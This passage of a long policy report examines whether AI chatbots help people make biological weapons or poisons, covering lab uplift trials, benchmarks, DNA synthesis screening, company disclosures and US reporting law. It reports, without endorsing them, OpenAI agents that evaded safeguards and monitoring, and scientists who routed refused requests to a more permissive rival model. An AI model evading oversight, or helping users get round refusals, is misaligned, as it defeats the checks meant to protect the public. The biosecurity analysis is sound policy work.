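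One group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the systems that normally block dangerous biology content switched off. The models included o3 from the start and GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks. The other group could use the internet but not AI. Before the results came out, biology experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) estimated how many participants would finish the three core tasks.

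| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for finishing all three core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The forecasters overestimated what novices could do with the internet. They also expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it had no detectable effect. The difference between four people and five could easily be due to chance.

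AI did help with parts of the work. The group that had it grew cells about six days sooner and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The advantage in growing cells was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session, but narrowly missed significance among all participants.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of finishing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lay between 0.69 and 2.35. Starting from the 6.6 per cent who finished without AI, the estimate works out as follows:

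Best estimate: 6.6% × 1.32 ≈ 8.7%

Low end: 6.6% × 0.69 ≈ 4.6%

High end: 6.6% × 2.35 ≈ 15.5%

The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. So few people finished that the researchers would have missed a doubling of the odds of success about two times in three.

The Journal reported that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow some of ChatGPT's answers. Most of the trial's participants were a stage beyond high school and had two months, free materials and models of the same generation, yet about 19 in 20 did not finish. The employees may still have been right about answers on poisons, which the trial did not cover.

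METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and had a researcher among the trial's leaders, reported that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as high. A novice who becomes five times better at laboratory work still has to want to hurt people, obtain the materials and avoid being caught.

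### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks complicates many readers' view that the trial proved chatbots can't replace hands-on skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looked at the task of assembling DNA, which only 12 people in the AI group completed. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right components from a list, which a computer can do.

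Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people in the AI group used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had both the right components and the right method. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, or 41 per cent. The original researchers had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, which put the success rate at 21 per cent and suggested that the other 44 had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had asked for several components, only some of which were right. Models had often given the rest of the 56 wrong advice.

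The 41 per cent figure is an upper estimate of how many novices could manage the practical part, because those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway, and it covers only one task. But it changes what the trial implies about the future, because a new OpenAI model can give better advice even though it won't improve anyone's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions better. They expect a new trial might find more uplift.

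No trial of this size with 2026 models appears to have been published. METR reports that the first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that developers released four leading models while it was running. METR recommends a new trial about every six months. It also warns that such trials may underestimate what a model can do for someone who has learned to use it well, since 40 per cent of the AI group never showed the models a photograph of their work.

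### Written and computer-based tasks

Novices gain far more from AI on tasks that require no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave people without biological expertise difficult questions and computer tasks from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those given AI could use several models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

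| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not reported |

Across all the tests, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87), and other publications have repeated the phrase. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

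Odds without AI: 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053

Odds with AI: 0.17 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.205

Ratio of the odds: 0.205 ÷ 0.053 ≈ 3.9, or 4.16 with the unrounded figures

Ratio of the accuracies: 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4

Either way the improvement is large, though novices with AI still got about five answers in six wrong. Few people took part. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and 47 people who could program did the computer tasks, usually one each.

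The long-form virology test was the only one of the eight in which AI did not help. The researchers gave every participant in that test the scientific paper containing the key method, so nobody had to find it. They suspect this is why the advantage disappeared, although they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests. If they are right, much of a chatbot's value to a novice lies in finding the right document. That partly supports the argument that the information is already in books, but the books are of little use to someone who doesn't know which one to read.

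Thirty-five per cent of participants said explanations of concepts had helped them most, and 25 per cent said finding information had. The researchers gave more weight to the correction of serious errors, which was much more common in answers written with AI. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were either ignoring good advice or failing to ask for it.

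Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is worrying, but a count of refusals would be stronger evidence than participants not mentioning them, and several models' safeguards have since changed.

### What the benchmarks add

A benchmark tests the model by itself, so developers can run it on every new version. The Virology Capabilities Test has questions about how to do laboratory work with viruses and work out why an experiment failed. Each question requires the person or model to pick every correct statement from a list, with no credit for a partly correct selection, which helps explain why experts score so low. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet but not AI.

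In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025), Justen tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the written part of the virology test more than quadrupled in that time, and o3 scored twice as high as the expert virologists. OpenAI's November 2026 model scored higher still, at about 61 per cent against the experts' 21.6 per cent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio switched off OpenAI's biology monitors for that test and left out any question the model refused, so the score measures the model's knowledge, not what a member of the public could get from it.

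GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by only about three percentage points on this test and did worse than earlier models on two others. SecureBio saw no sudden jump in biological ability.

Reflection AI notes that the virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and does not measure whether anyone succeeds in a laboratory or how much a model improves a user's work. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of the gap between such tests and actual danger, written by Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who spent years working on biodefence. The 2025 laboratory trial is evidence of this gap. Its participants had o3, which METR says outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts in their own specialities, but they finished no more often than people with a search engine.

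Low scores used to be reassuring because a model that knows less than an expert can't replace one. A high score removes that reassurance, but it doesn't by itself show that the model can replace an expert.

### People who already have training

A trained biologist knows which questions to ask, notices wrong answers and can do the practical work. For these reasons, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices would. It adds that experts could use AI to work in a neighbouring field they don't know well.

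There is little direct evidence. Anthropic ran two trials of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. In one, participants wrote a virology procedure. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's system card, reports that people using the new model made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete procedure. In the other trial, which used a catastrophic scenario, reviewers judged no plan to be both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed.

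These figures compare one model with another, so they can't show how much AI improved the participants' performance. Newer models didn't always do better, since Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5. Like the Amazon study, the trials tested writing.

Anthropic has nevertheless become more worried. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." In August it reached a similar conclusion about Fable 5, the public version. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones, partly because the model's weaknesses limit how much it can substitute for scarce experts.

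Anthropic has a commercial reason to play down such dangers, but also a reputation for caution to maintain. The larger problem is how little evidence there is. In a review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that the human assessments behind Anthropic's judgement may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, one unusually gifted or cautious participant could change the conclusion.

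### The dispute over practical barriers

Sceptics think a lack of written information was never the main obstacle to biological weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University argued that even state programmes with plenty of money and trained scientists struggled, because much of the necessary skill passed between colleagues and was never written down. Researchers call this tacit knowledge. An attacker also needs equipment and materials, and some suppliers check who is ordering DNA. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford made a similar argument to the *New York Times*, saying that plausible text is not the same as what someone would need to act.

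The laboratory trial gives the sceptics good support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show the hand movements. The AI group thought less of the models in the eighth week than in the second. Unlike a real attacker, participants also did not have to set up a laboratory, buy anything or hide what they were doing.

Kevin Esvelt, who gave his chatbot transcripts to the *Times*, is among those worried, and Hamza Chaudhry spoke to the *Journal* about how AI might help lone attackers and terrorist groups. Such people may have no knowledgeable colleague to ask. A chatbot can help them plan, explain a step repeatedly, adapt the explanation to what they already know and suggest why something went wrong. A book can't do any of this, so sceptics address only part of the worry when they point out that the facts are already in print.

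Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) challenge the sceptical case most directly in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio. They argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. Basic manual techniques, they say, take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but think the simplest kinds of biological misuse would not require it.

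The trial fits the first half of their argument. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But very few people in either group could complete the whole sequence, and some of the later steps were too hard for nearly everyone. Jia and colleagues' claim that basic skills would be enough for a dangerous result is harder to check, because testing it would be unethical.

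Machines may eventually do some of the practical work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment, so the person making the request needs much less skill. People still had to build and supply the laboratory and deal with several breakdowns, and Turner points out that its creators did not show that a novice could do anything dangerous with it. For now, an attacker would need access to a rare and expensive laboratory whose owners could see what it was making.

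### Poisons

Most of the queries in the Journal's report concerned poisons, and hardly any of this research applies to them. The laboratory trial and many of the written tests were about viruses. Amazon included chemical weapons, but in scenarios with at least 100 casualties. None of these studies measured whether a chatbot helps someone poison one person.

Poisoning one person usually takes less skill and equipment than making a biological weapon, so more people could do it without a chatbot's help. If, hypothetically, 80 of 100 determined people could find what they needed in a library, a chatbot could make the difference for at most 20. But the practical barriers that stopped the novices in Massachusetts offer less protection against poisoning, so an answer that does make a difference is more likely to lead to a death.

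A chatbot may also help someone acting in anger, who would not have spent a week reading. An immediate answer shortens the time in which that person might calm down or confide in somebody. No trial has measured this effect, and such a trial would be hard to design.

Prosecutors in Seoul accused a woman of killing two people with drugs and used her ChatGPT history as evidence. Landes's *Could It Kill Someone?* reports that prosecutors say the conversations investigators recovered show her researching lethal combinations beforehand, and calls this South Korea's first murder case with such evidence. OECD's *ChatGPT Implicated in Multiple Fatal Incidents* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, treats the woman's guilt as established and calls the chatbot's role "pivotal", but that was for the court to decide.

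Prosecutors can use such records as evidence of the defendant's state of mind, to argue that a death was planned, without showing that she needed the chatbot. The public accounts don't establish whether she could have learned the same thing from a leaflet or a search engine. If she could have, ChatGPT gave her little uplift, even if the records helped to convict her.

The same OECD entry mentions a student in California who died of an overdose after getting advice about drugs from ChatGPT. Nobody in that account meant to kill anyone. Bad advice protected the public when it held back the novices in the laboratory, but it can kill a user who takes the substance.

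### Who gains most

Novices showed the largest measured uplift, on written and computer-based tasks, but they started from almost nothing, and in the laboratory most of the advantage disappeared before the end of the work. For biological weapons, the greater concern is more likely to be people with some training who lack only one or two pieces of expertise, because a modest improvement might be enough for them to succeed.

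This is an inference, and one result counts mildly against it. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biological experience benefited more from AI when growing cells. But the study had deliberately recruited beginners, so even its most experienced participants had very little training. A trial comparing how trained biologists perform in a laboratory with and without AI would settle the question, but none has been published.

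With poisons, the order is probably reversed. A chemist or a nurse has little to learn from a chatbot about what is toxic, while someone with no training and no patience for research might learn something they would never have looked up. Such a person could kill one or a few people. The users in the Journal's report may have included both trained and untrained people, but OpenAI has published nothing about what training they had, and it may have had only their questions to judge most of them by.

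## How did developers and lawmakers respond?

OpenAI responded to the Journal by defending its safeguards in general terms. No government official or member of Congress appears to have responded publicly to the article. AI companies took several steps against biological weapons in 2026, but some came before the report, and the companies gave other reasons for the later ones.

### OpenAI's reply

As Pearl summarises it, OpenAI told the Journal that it designs its models to turn down harmful requests and evaluates them for safety before release. It also said, apparently in the Journal's paraphrase, that it can "identify and disrupt attempts to use its models to obtain harmful biological information." These statements and OpenAI's two comments about the users address only some of the Journal's claims:

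| The Journal's claim | OpenAI's reported reply |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of users asked about poisons and biological weapons | Most of the queries concerned poisons |
| Some of them received detailed answers | OpenAI designs its models to refuse harmful requests |
| OpenAI banned the users and did not tell the authorities | It refers queries when it judges the danger credible and real |
| Experts judged some answers "deadly accurate" | None reported |
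| OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating | None reported |
| Executives told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often | None reported |

The second reply doesn't answer the claim beside it, because a model designed to refuse can still fail to do so. OpenAI did not say how often ChatGPT failed to refuse these users.

OpenAI's claim that it can detect misuse is better supported, because it found and banned these users. But "disrupt" could mean that a monitor blocked an answer before the user saw it, or that staff closed the account a week later. The claim also refers only to biological information, although most of the queries concerned poisons. If the wording is the Journal's, OpenAI may not have intended that limit.

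OpenAI does not seem to have commented further on the report. Coverage of the article includes no reply from Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI, although the Journal's sources included staff from several AI companies.

### The June letter on synthetic DNA

Seven weeks before the Journal's report, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders. The Foundation for American Innovation, one of the organisers, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). (Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA.) Meta's chief AI officer also signed, but nobody from xAI did. Other signatories included OpenAI's Boaz Barak, as well as Kevin Esvelt and David Relman, who had both told the *New York Times* about dangerous chatbot answers.

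The signatories called the evidence on the present threat of chatbot-aided biological attacks "genuinely mixed", but saw a real possibility that AI would give would-be attackers the knowledge they had lacked to make such weapons. They also argued that screening was worthwhile regardless of the risk from AI, because scientists had known for more than two decades how to rebuild some viruses from pieces of DNA.

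The measure would cost AI companies little, because the DNA industry would do the screening. But executives of DNA manufacturers, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed. Many of the largest manufacturers already screen voluntarily, so a legal requirement would mostly add costs for competitors that don't.

### How DNA screening works

Laboratories routinely order DNA online. A customer sends the sequence of genetic letters they want, and the manufacturer makes and ships the DNA. Manufacturers that screen their orders use software to compare each sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", such as parts of dangerous viruses. They also check that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the DNA. If the software flags an order, a specialist examines it and decides whether the company should fill it.

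Automated screening of DNA orders is cheap, but human review costs more because it takes skilled staff, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Human review of chatbot conversations is also expensive, but DNA companies have more time for it, since a laboratory can usually wait another day for a parcel. They also have a delivery address and often an institution they can call.

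DNA companies that screen orders can turn away someone who already has the instructions, whether those came from ChatGPT, an open-weight model, a textbook or a knowledgeable friend. A refusal by ChatGPT only works if the person has no other source. Christine Wormuth, who runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative and signed the letter, calls the purchase of synthetic DNA a critical point for this reason.

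The letter's signatories also wanted companies to keep records of what they sold. Investigators could then trace a threat to its source even if screening had missed it, which might deter some buyers. A chatbot company may have records of its users' questions, but a question is much weaker evidence of a plan than an order for the material.

Screening is most useful against someone who tries to build a virus, but it has large gaps. It can't stop someone who gets a pathogen from a laboratory or from nature, or who uses ordinary toxic chemicals, which aren't made from DNA. It would therefore have been irrelevant to many of the queries in the Journal's report.

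### The federal screening bill

In June 2026 no federal law required all DNA companies to screen orders. The industry had set up a voluntary scheme in 2009, and a federal framework followed in 2024. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, describes a gap in the framework's coverage of buyers without federal funding. President Donald Trump's May 2025 executive order on biological research told the White House science office to add enforcement to the framework and develop a strategy to close that gap.

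Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced a bill in January 2026 to make screening compulsory. Under the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, the Commerce Department would have a year to write rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, to people in the United States. The main provisions would:

- require companies to screen orders against a government list, giving priority to sequences that could create a pathogen with pandemic potential;
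- require them to verify customers' identity and legitimacy;
- create a confidential system for spotting suspicious orders that a customer has divided among several companies;
- subject companies to audits and unannounced tests, in which testers try to get a dangerous order through;
- allow courts to impose damages of up to $500,000 on an individual and $750,000 on a company.

The bill also tries to limit the burden on legitimate science. Universities and other institutions with a good record could get a faster review, and companies would not have to check customers who buy clearly harmless products. OpenAI's vetted access for researchers works similarly.

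The bill as introduced does not expressly require companies to keep records of their orders, although record-keeping was one of the letter's main requests. Auditors would presumably need some records to check that a company had screened properly, but the bill does not specify what a company must keep or for how long.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, described the bill as moving slowly through Congress. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told him that the proposal was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial", and hoped the letter would speed it up. Later that month, on 24 June, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) quoted the letter when he wrote to the White House science office about AI and the trade in synthetic DNA. Congress was therefore already discussing AI and biological weapons a month before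 the Journal's report.

### OpenAI's biodefence plan

OpenAI published its own plan the same month. The company assumes that AI models with advanced biological skills will spread, and wants governments and scientists to use them for defence before "less responsible actors" can use similar models for harm. Besides vetted access to its biology models, OpenAI promised to support work on treatments and vaccines, early outbreak detection, and emergency preparation. It also promised to measure whether AI was making biological attacks easier to commit or easier to withstand.

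Some of this work would help even if every chatbot safeguard failed. Faster detection and better protective equipment limit an outbreak whether it is deliberate or natural. But the plan mainly addresses epidemics, so it would do little to protect someone whose relative had asked ChatGPT about a toxin.

The plan mentions DNA screening only briefly, as one way to strengthen biodefence more broadly. It lists monitoring and abuse investigations among OpenAI's safeguards, but does not explain when the company would report a user to the authorities.

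### What the companies did after the report

| Date (2026) | Step | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules and backs a Californian bill on DNA screening | A recent jump in AI capabilities |
| 10 September | Anthropic describes biological research for which people had used its models | A responsibility to disclose misuse |
| 15 September | OpenAI backs three federal bills on biology and AI | To help stop AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons |
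| 30 November | Anthropic pauses the general release of new frontier models | Its misuse filters need to improve |

OpenAI's September statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), did not mention the Journal's report. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote mostly about the prospect of AI systems speeding up the development of their successors. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) connected the statement with that concern and with incidents in which OpenAI's agents had gone out of control.

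Lehane wanted Congress to require common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents from the few companies that build the most capable models. He conceded that those companies "largely set their own rules" for the most serious risks. The companies set their own rules for the decisions the Journal described, including how to rate GPT-5 and what to do about users who asked about weapons.

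OpenAI did not want the new rules to be used to restrict open-weight models. Lehane argued that most of these models compete on cost and control rather than ability, and that the country needs both open-weight and closed models. This argument is reasonable commercially and scientifically, but measures such as DNA screening become more important if open-weight models remain freely available and keep improving.

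Lehane also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature. One of them, AB 1864, would require DNA manufacturers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines to follow federal screening standards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of the other bills that day but had not yet decided on AB 1864. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four bills and had reconsidered because of the jump in capabilities, but he did not say which ones.

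A signatory of the June letter, writing in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, praised California for acting but warned that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to get around. The federal bill includes audits and penalties, and the same writer argued that a rule without them is effectively voluntary.

On 15 September OpenAI endorsed the Web of Biological Data Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Scale Biology Act, according to Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain* (2026). EFE's *OpenAI respalda proyectos de ley en EEUU sobre IA* (2026) describes the package as covering AI's biological risks and the defensive technology AI could help create. OpenAI also supported a provision of the FRONTIER Act that would require leading AI companies to submit their models to independent safety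 assessors.

The Cotton–Klobuchar bill was not among those Reuters named. Its absence doesn't mean OpenAI had changed its mind, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the June letter applauding the efforts under way in Congress. DNA screening would not have changed how ChatGPT answers questions. Of the measures OpenAI backed that week, independent assessment came closest to addressing the problem the Journal described, because an outside assessor could measure how often a model's safeguards fail. Whether the assessor would do so depends on which tests it has to run and whether it can see records of real use.

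### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic published far more about its users than OpenAI had. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence about its own product.

| Research | How far the safeguards stopped it |
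|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | A filter blocked the grant application that first drew Anthropic's attention, but Claude later helped to edit related work |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Filters kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, which answered thousands of messages |
| How relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application in about an hour |
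| A catalogue of venoms and a system for designing new ones | Filters let most of the work through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Filters let most of the work through |

ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, opens by saying that Anthropic "has blocked efforts by bad actors". Both "blocked" and "bad actors" are too strong for the biology cases. Filters clearly blocked requests in the first case and limited the help in the second, but Claude did much of the work that the other researchers wanted. Anthropic banned accounts in these cases, but only after the users had received most of their answers. The company described these users as working scientists and did not assert that they intended harm.

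All five cases involved dual-use research. Anthropic had designed its filter mainly to keep novices from making known catastrophic weapons, so the filter worked as intended when it let the toxin research through. In the last two cases, Anthropic said it imposed the bans because Claude had been used from unsupported countries.

Unlike those in the Journal's report, the users were professionals who wanted help with long projects, and several were in state-supported programmes. Anthropic argued that users who openly state malice are often unsophisticated, while capable ones will make their work look harmless. If so, the ChatGPT user who spoke of harming family members was probably not a skilled attacker, but poisoning someone may not require skill.

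Anthropic's account also shows how little one company's refusals and bans can achieve. In the first case, the scientists reached Claude through a platform that hid where they were. Its developer also set it up to use a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and told government authorities and the other AI companies affected, but the operator was back within days. If the rival model had also refused, the scientists would have gained nothing by switching, which is an argument for common industry standards.

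Anthropic concluded from these cases that filters can't reliably identify a user's intentions in advanced biology, and that companies can safely offer the most powerful biological help only through programmes for vetted users. It wanted companies to keep enough data to detect misuse, and to consider who users are and where they work as well as what they ask. OpenAI was developing the same kind of programme. The approach is sensible for professional science, but an ordinary ChatGPT user has no institution to vet, so OpenAI still has to judge that person largely by what they type.

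Anthropic's disclosure also has gaps. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly to protect the scientists, so outsiders can't check its judgement that the work was worrying. It chose notable cases rather than typical ones. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not report how many members of the public had asked Claude about poisons or biological weapons, so its figures can't be compared with the Journal's "hundreds".

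Even so, Anthropic named the models involved, explained what its filters had and hadn't stopped, and estimated how much Claude had helped in the bird flu case. OpenAI could publish the same information about the users in the Journal's report without identifying them or revealing the answers.

### Anthropic's pause on releases

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improved. He separately delayed training of the next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay.

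A pause on releases prevents a new model from giving the public dangerous answers while Anthropic works on its filters. It doesn't change the answers people can get from models already available, from Anthropic or anyone else. Its value also depends on how much better the filters have to become before Anthropic resumes releases. A published failure rate would let outsiders judge that decision.

### Officials and Congress

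Senators questioned OpenAI repeatedly in September 2026, but their questions were about the Hugging Face breach and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. On 9 September Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Altman about new evidence that the agents had evaded safeguards and monitoring more widely than the company had disclosed. He was also troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of these failures.

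The next day Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management, opened an investigation into the breach. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. That week Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Such a pause could keep more capable models from the public, but it would not by itself determine how companies should respond when someone asks an existing chatbot how to make a poison.

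OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans responded to the senators by citing the company's "extensive investigation" of the breach and the detailed report it had published. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable report on the weapons queries, and the coverage of the senators' inquiries mentions no request for one.

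## Did any law require OpenAI to report these users?

No American law in force in July 2026 appears to have required OpenAI to report the users in the Journal's article to the authorities. Federal law lets a company pass on a user's messages in an emergency but doesn't require it to, and California's law on AI incidents covers only much larger dangers. This appears not to have changed by early December 2026, but by then victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, were arguing in a federal court that OpenAI should have warned the police about the killer, whom it had banned from ChatGPT months earlier.

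### What federal law permits

According to coverage of the Journal's report, no federal law required OpenAI to report the users. The most relevant federal statutes support this.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when companies that carry or store the public's messages can disclose them. In the text published by FindLaw, a legal reference site, the Act forbids such a company to knowingly disclose what its customers write, then lists exceptions in which it "may" do so. In an emergency, the company may give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. A similar exception covers customer records. These exceptions permit disclosure but do not require it, so a company that discloses nothing does not break the Act.

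This exception suits an imminent attack better than slow preparation. Someone who asks how to make a biological weapon may be months away from having one, so a company could be seriously worried and still doubt that it faced an emergency. Another exception covers messages that seem to concern a crime, but only if the company obtained them "inadvertently". That word doesn't fit well, because OpenAI's monitors scan conversations on purpose. The Act also defines a governmental entity as an American one. The users in the Journal's report were spread around the world, and to report those abroad, OpenAI might have had to go through an American agency such as the FBI.

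It is unclear whether the Act covers ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases, found that OpenAI had not shown either that the Act applies to ChatGPT or that the company could not itself consent to disclosure. The Act lets either the sender or the addressee of a message agree to its release, and a person who types to ChatGPT is arguably writing to OpenAI. Corley was deciding whether to keep court papers secret, so she did not make a final ruling on the Act's scope. If other courts go further and hold that the Act does not apply, OpenAI will have more freedom to report users but no new duty to do so.

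Online services must report one kind of crime, the sexual exploitation of children. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* requires a service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. The duty also covers child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. A service with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

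Even this duty doesn't require a service to look for the material. It applies only to apparent offences, and if the evidence shows that an offence "may be planned or imminent", the service again "may" report it. Congress has therefore not made companies report future crimes even in the area where it has been strictest. A question about how to make a poison usually concerns, at worst, a crime the user has yet to commit.

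Another federal offence, misprision of felony, applies to a person who knows that someone has committed a felony and conceals it. Courts have generally required an active step to hide the crime, so silence alone is not enough. Asking a chatbot a question is rarely a felony, and banning the user who asked it does not hide anything from the police.

### California and New York

California and New York have both passed laws that require AI developers to report a "critical safety incident". California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, so it could not apply to an incident that OpenAI discovered in 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of these events:

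- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk;
- harm results because a catastrophic risk has come true.

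Only the last of these could arise from a user's query. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do this is by giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

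A query counts as a critical safety incident only if harm follows, and the harm has to come from a danger on that scale. If ChatGPT gave someone expert-level help with a contagious pathogen and an outbreak followed, OpenAI would probably have to report it. If a user poisoned one relative, OpenAI would not have to, even if the relative died, because the plan never endangered more than 50 people. Many answers about poisons would also fall under the exclusion for public information.

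A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so it would matter during an outbreak that was still spreading, but not after a threat that nobody had carried out. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill could give the impression that any threat to life is enough, because it summarises the shorter deadline as applying when an incident "presents an imminent threat".

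It is also not certain which versions of ChatGPT the law covers. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later rounds of training, and OpenAI has not published the total for GPT-5.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to report dangerous users, the state could penalise it for breaking that promise. In a June 2025 post on biology, separate from its framework, OpenAI said only that it "may" notify the police in egregious cases.

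The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks with the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention journalists, so OpenAI's employees may have had little protection under it when they spoke to the Journal. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to Counsel Stack, a legal research service. So outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has filed any, although the state must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

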